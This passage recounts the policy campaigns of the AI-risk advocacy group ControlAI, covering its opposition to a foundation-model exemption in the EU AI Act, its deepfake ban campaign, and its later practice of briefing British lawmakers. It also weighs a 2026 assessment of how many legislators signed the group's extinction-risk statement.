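After Bletchley, ControlAI ran two more short campaigns. In November and December 2023 it opposed an exemption for foundation models in the European Union's AI Act, and from December 2023 to June 2024 it sought a ban on deepfakes. It later gave up short campaigns and began briefing lawmakers individually about extinction risk. ControlAI does not name Axiotes in its accounts of this work. Mike Narouei, his later partner on *Making God*, directed films for the group.

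### Foundation models and the EU AI Act

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that other companies build products on. By the end of October 2023 the EU's negotiators seemed to agree that the AI Act should regulate such models. Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that in November France, with support from Germany and Italy, came out against binding rules and the talks stalled. The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

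On 23 November about thirty industry groups also objected on technical grounds, telling the negotiators that the idea of a "high-impact" foundation model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). They preferred information sharing and help with compliance.

ControlAI wanted the EU AI Act to bind the developers of foundation models. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argued that an exemption would leave the most powerful models unregulated and make small businesses liable for harm caused by models they had only built on. This was a shrewd argument against governments that said they were protecting European AI companies.

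Its main tactic was another poll. YouGov surveyed about 4,400 adults in France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 21 and 28 November. According to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), more than 80% of respondents in each country thought the Act should hold developers wholly or partly responsible for harm from their models. More than two thirds wanted developers to prove their models safe. Davies reported the first result as support for making developers, instead of smaller firms, liable, but that figure included people who thought developers were only partly responsible.

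In early December, negotiators agreed a text without the exemption. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 and national governments followed in May. Under the Act, developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report the results to the EU's AI Office, as Fortune (2025) explained. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the moratorium threshold that Miotti and Wasil had proposed. These duties are lighter than the one ControlAI had polled on, because developers must look for risks and reduce them but need not prove that a model is safe.

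ControlAI lists the defeat of the exemption as its own achievement. It did oppose the exemption, but YouGov finished the poll only days before the deal, and others were making the same case. Atomium, a European science and democracy group, wrote to the French, German and Italian leaders on 26 November, and AI experts wrote to the German government two days later. ControlAI's list of press coverage has only one article from those weeks, the one by Davies.

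### The campaign to ban deepfakes

British law already made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake without consent, but not to make one. ControlAI wanted a ban at every stage of production and distribution, covering fraud and political fakes as well as sexual images. Sophie Toura, a policy analyst at the group, made the case in *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024), an article that ControlAI paid to place in a Scottish political magazine. She argued that enforcing the existing law meant pursuing millions of people, many of them anonymous. She thought it would be easier to make a small number of AI companies and cloud providers install safeguards. This approach would work less well against free software that people run on their own computers.

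On its campaign page, ControlAI also dismissed watermarks, the hidden marks that some developers add to AI-generated images, because AI could easily remove them.

Much of the work targeted politicians. Two days after Toura's article appeared, Kevin Stewart, a member of the Scottish Parliament (MSP), lodged a motion, *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024), supporting "the goals of the ControlAI campaign". He asked the British government to consider making it a crime to create or spread deepfakes, and holding model developers and service providers liable for negligence. Eighteen other MSPs, out of 129 in total, signed the motion. By June 2024, according to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators publicly supported the policy, and the group had drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

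ControlAI also says it "spearheaded" an international coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. But the Future of Life Institute, an American group led by Max Tegmark, says in *Combatting Deepfakes* that it launched the campaign in February 2024 and that ControlAI was one of the campaign's supporters. Both accounts could be partly true, since ControlAI may have recruited members for a campaign the institute ran.

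The UK Government soon promised a much narrower law. On 16 April, it announced in *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation* (2024) that anyone who maliciously made a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent would face a criminal record and an unlimited fine. ControlAI lists this press release among its coverage, but the release does not mention the group. The bill containing the offence fell when Parliament dissolved for the July election.

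The law firm Howard Kennedy noted that Labour had promised a similar ban in its manifesto and that the new government said in January 2025 it would legislate. Parliament created the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That December, ministers announced further offences of making or supplying "nudification" tools, which edit photographs to make people appear undressed, according to BBC News' *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025).

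The plan for nudification tools is the closest the government came to ControlAI's demand, because it targets the people who make and supply the tools. But it covers only one kind of deepfake, and a more obvious origin is the think tank Labour Together. In March 2024 it proposed banning these tools and making AI developers and web hosts take reasonable steps against misuse (Hern, 2024, *Labour considers banning AI tools that fake nude images*). ControlAI may have helped keep the subject in front of politicians, but the laws that followed dealt with sexual images, which women's groups and victims were also campaigning about.

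### Narouei's films and the Davos demonstration

Narouei filmed, produced and edited *Your Identity Isn't Yours* at ControlAI, according to his biography in Axiotes's fundraising post. The film was probably part of the deepfake campaign, because its title resembles the warning on ControlAI's campaign page that deepfakes can "steal your face, your voice, and your identity".

According to the biography, his AI risk films drew 60 million views. It also says he led a crew of 40 on a commercial that cost over £100,000 and drew 32 million "views/engagements" in a month. It does not name the client, so the commercial may not have been ControlAI's. Both audience figures come from the makers and do not separate paid advertising from views that people chose. The 32 million figure also combines watching a video with liking or sharing it.

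The biography also describes a live deepfake demonstration with Tegmark at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It gives no year, but January 2024 is likely. Tegmark was there that month and told *Forbes* that almost all deepfakes should be illegal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Year of Fake*.

According to the biography, the *Washington Post* and Swissinfo covered the demonstration. A *Post* report from the forum, republished by IOL, mentions Tegmark only as a speaker, and Swissinfo's *Deep fake videos haunt World Economic Forum* (2024) is about fake videos of the forum's speeches. Neither article mentions Narouei, ControlAI or a demonstration, though the outlets may have covered it in other articles.

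### Using a present harm to win support

Deepfakes were a promising subject for a campaign in early 2024. The *Post* found that leaders at Davos were worrying less about AI ending humanity and more about fakes and lost jobs. By campaigning on deepfakes, a group concerned with extinction could meet politicians who would not yet discuss superintelligence. It could also establish the principle that developers are responsible for what their models do. A legislator who accepted that for fake images might later accept it for more dangerous abilities.

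But people can support a deepfake law without supporting action on extinction. Neither Toura's article nor Stewart's motion mentions extinction or superintelligence, so the MSPs who signed the motion had not taken a position on either. A government can also ban sexual deepfakes and consider the matter closed without limiting the largest models. Campaigners' candour is also open to question if they give one danger as their reason for wanting regulation but worry more about another.

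ControlAI's supporters and critics argued about this online in early 2026. The person who devised its current strategy had published an essay accusing the AI safety community of repeatedly finding clever reasons not to tell politicians about the risk of extinction. The strategist called this habit "the Spectre" and wrote that ControlAI had once given in to it, starting with short campaigns on the summit, the AI Act and deepfakes partly to begin attracting funding. After raising money for a longer campaign on superintelligence, ControlAI first used traditional lobbying methods. Their results were unclear, and ControlAI could not easily tell how much it had contributed to events, so it turned to the Direct Institutional Plan.

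One critic was glad that ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes, because they thought campaigns about current issues often led people into dishonest scaremongering. Another called the campaign page misleading and its statistics cherry-picked, and suspected that the campaign's real aim had been to slow AI down. The strategist denied that the campaign had misled anyone, saying that deepfakes did make fraud and sexual abuse easier and that a policy report gave the fuller arguments.

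The charge of exaggeration is weak, since the page's main claims about abuse and fraud were true. The suspicion about motive is harder to dismiss, given what the strategist had said about funding. But a person can want to slow AI down and also sincerely oppose deepfakes, and a funder's preference for short campaigns does not explain why ControlAI chose this one. Both sides agreed that ControlAI should not run another campaign like it.

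### Briefing lawmakers directly

ControlAI's later method is to contact lawmakers, meet them, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a public statement. It then asks supportive lawmakers to do more, such as speak in a debate or propose an amendment. These briefings are part of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, whose premise is that most politicians have never heard the case about superintelligence and that many will support action once they have.

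The statement on ControlAI's website notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, which also included its deepfake pledge.

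When ControlAI first showed the wording to MPs and their aides, they said that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 legislators had signed. But the statement does not include ControlAI's current *Superintelligent AI* demand, a ban on superintelligence, so a legislator could sign it while supporting nothing stronger than ordinary safety regulation.

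### The 2026 assessment

The most detailed evaluation of this work is by lgonza and a co-author, who counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, about evenly split between MPs and peers, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on Parliament. Nearly half of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards.

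The co-authors compared this with eight other British campaigns, looking at how fast each recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk from superintelligence.

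Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

Their figures for the most similar campaigns allow a simple check:

| Campaign | Supporters | Months | Supporters per month | MPs per month | Parliamentary staff |
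|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | about 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 | about 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | about 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 | about 10–20 |

ControlAI does well on total supporters, but on MPs alone it only matches Zero Hour and is well behind the other two. Peers do not face voters, so signing probably carries less political risk for them. The co-authors reply, reasonably, that the other causes were familiar when their campaigns began and superintelligence was not. They also rate ControlAI's request as demanding, which is generous for a statement that names no specific bill. A critic in the 2026 exchange noted that ControlAI then had the support of about 35 MPs, while a motion on the dangers of chatbots had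 attracted 33 that February.

The assessment's claim that ControlAI began with "zero contacts" in December 2024 is doubtful, because six months earlier ControlAI had claimed 64 supporters in British legislatures. Some of the MPs among them will have lost their seats in July 2024, but peers and MSPs were not up for election. Nine of the 19 MSPs behind Stewart's motion later signed the extinction statement, making up more than half of the 16 MSPs on ControlAI's list.

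If the new team started with no contacts, months of publicity and tens of millions of claimed views had produced nothing it could use in Parliament. The Scottish names suggest that the deepfake campaign did leave some useful relationships, and that the assessment slightly overstates the effect of the briefings. But the known overlap is small, and some of those MSPs may simply be willing to sign most statements about AI. Mass publicity seems to have added little directly. lgonza and the co-author estimate that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers produced five to ten signatories.

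The starting date is uncertain too. ControlAI says its systematic briefings began in November 2024, but a staff member says the first ones were in September. Counting from September would lower the rate from about eight supporters a month to six, which is still fast for a new subject.

The briefings have led to some parliamentary activity. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

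Sobel then went further with a bill to ban superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the British bill and a similar American one to growing fear of AI systems escaping human control, so ControlAI was not the only influence on lawmakers. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban in September. Their request is better evidence of support for ControlAI's main demand than the 125 signatures, because they explicitly asked for a ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.
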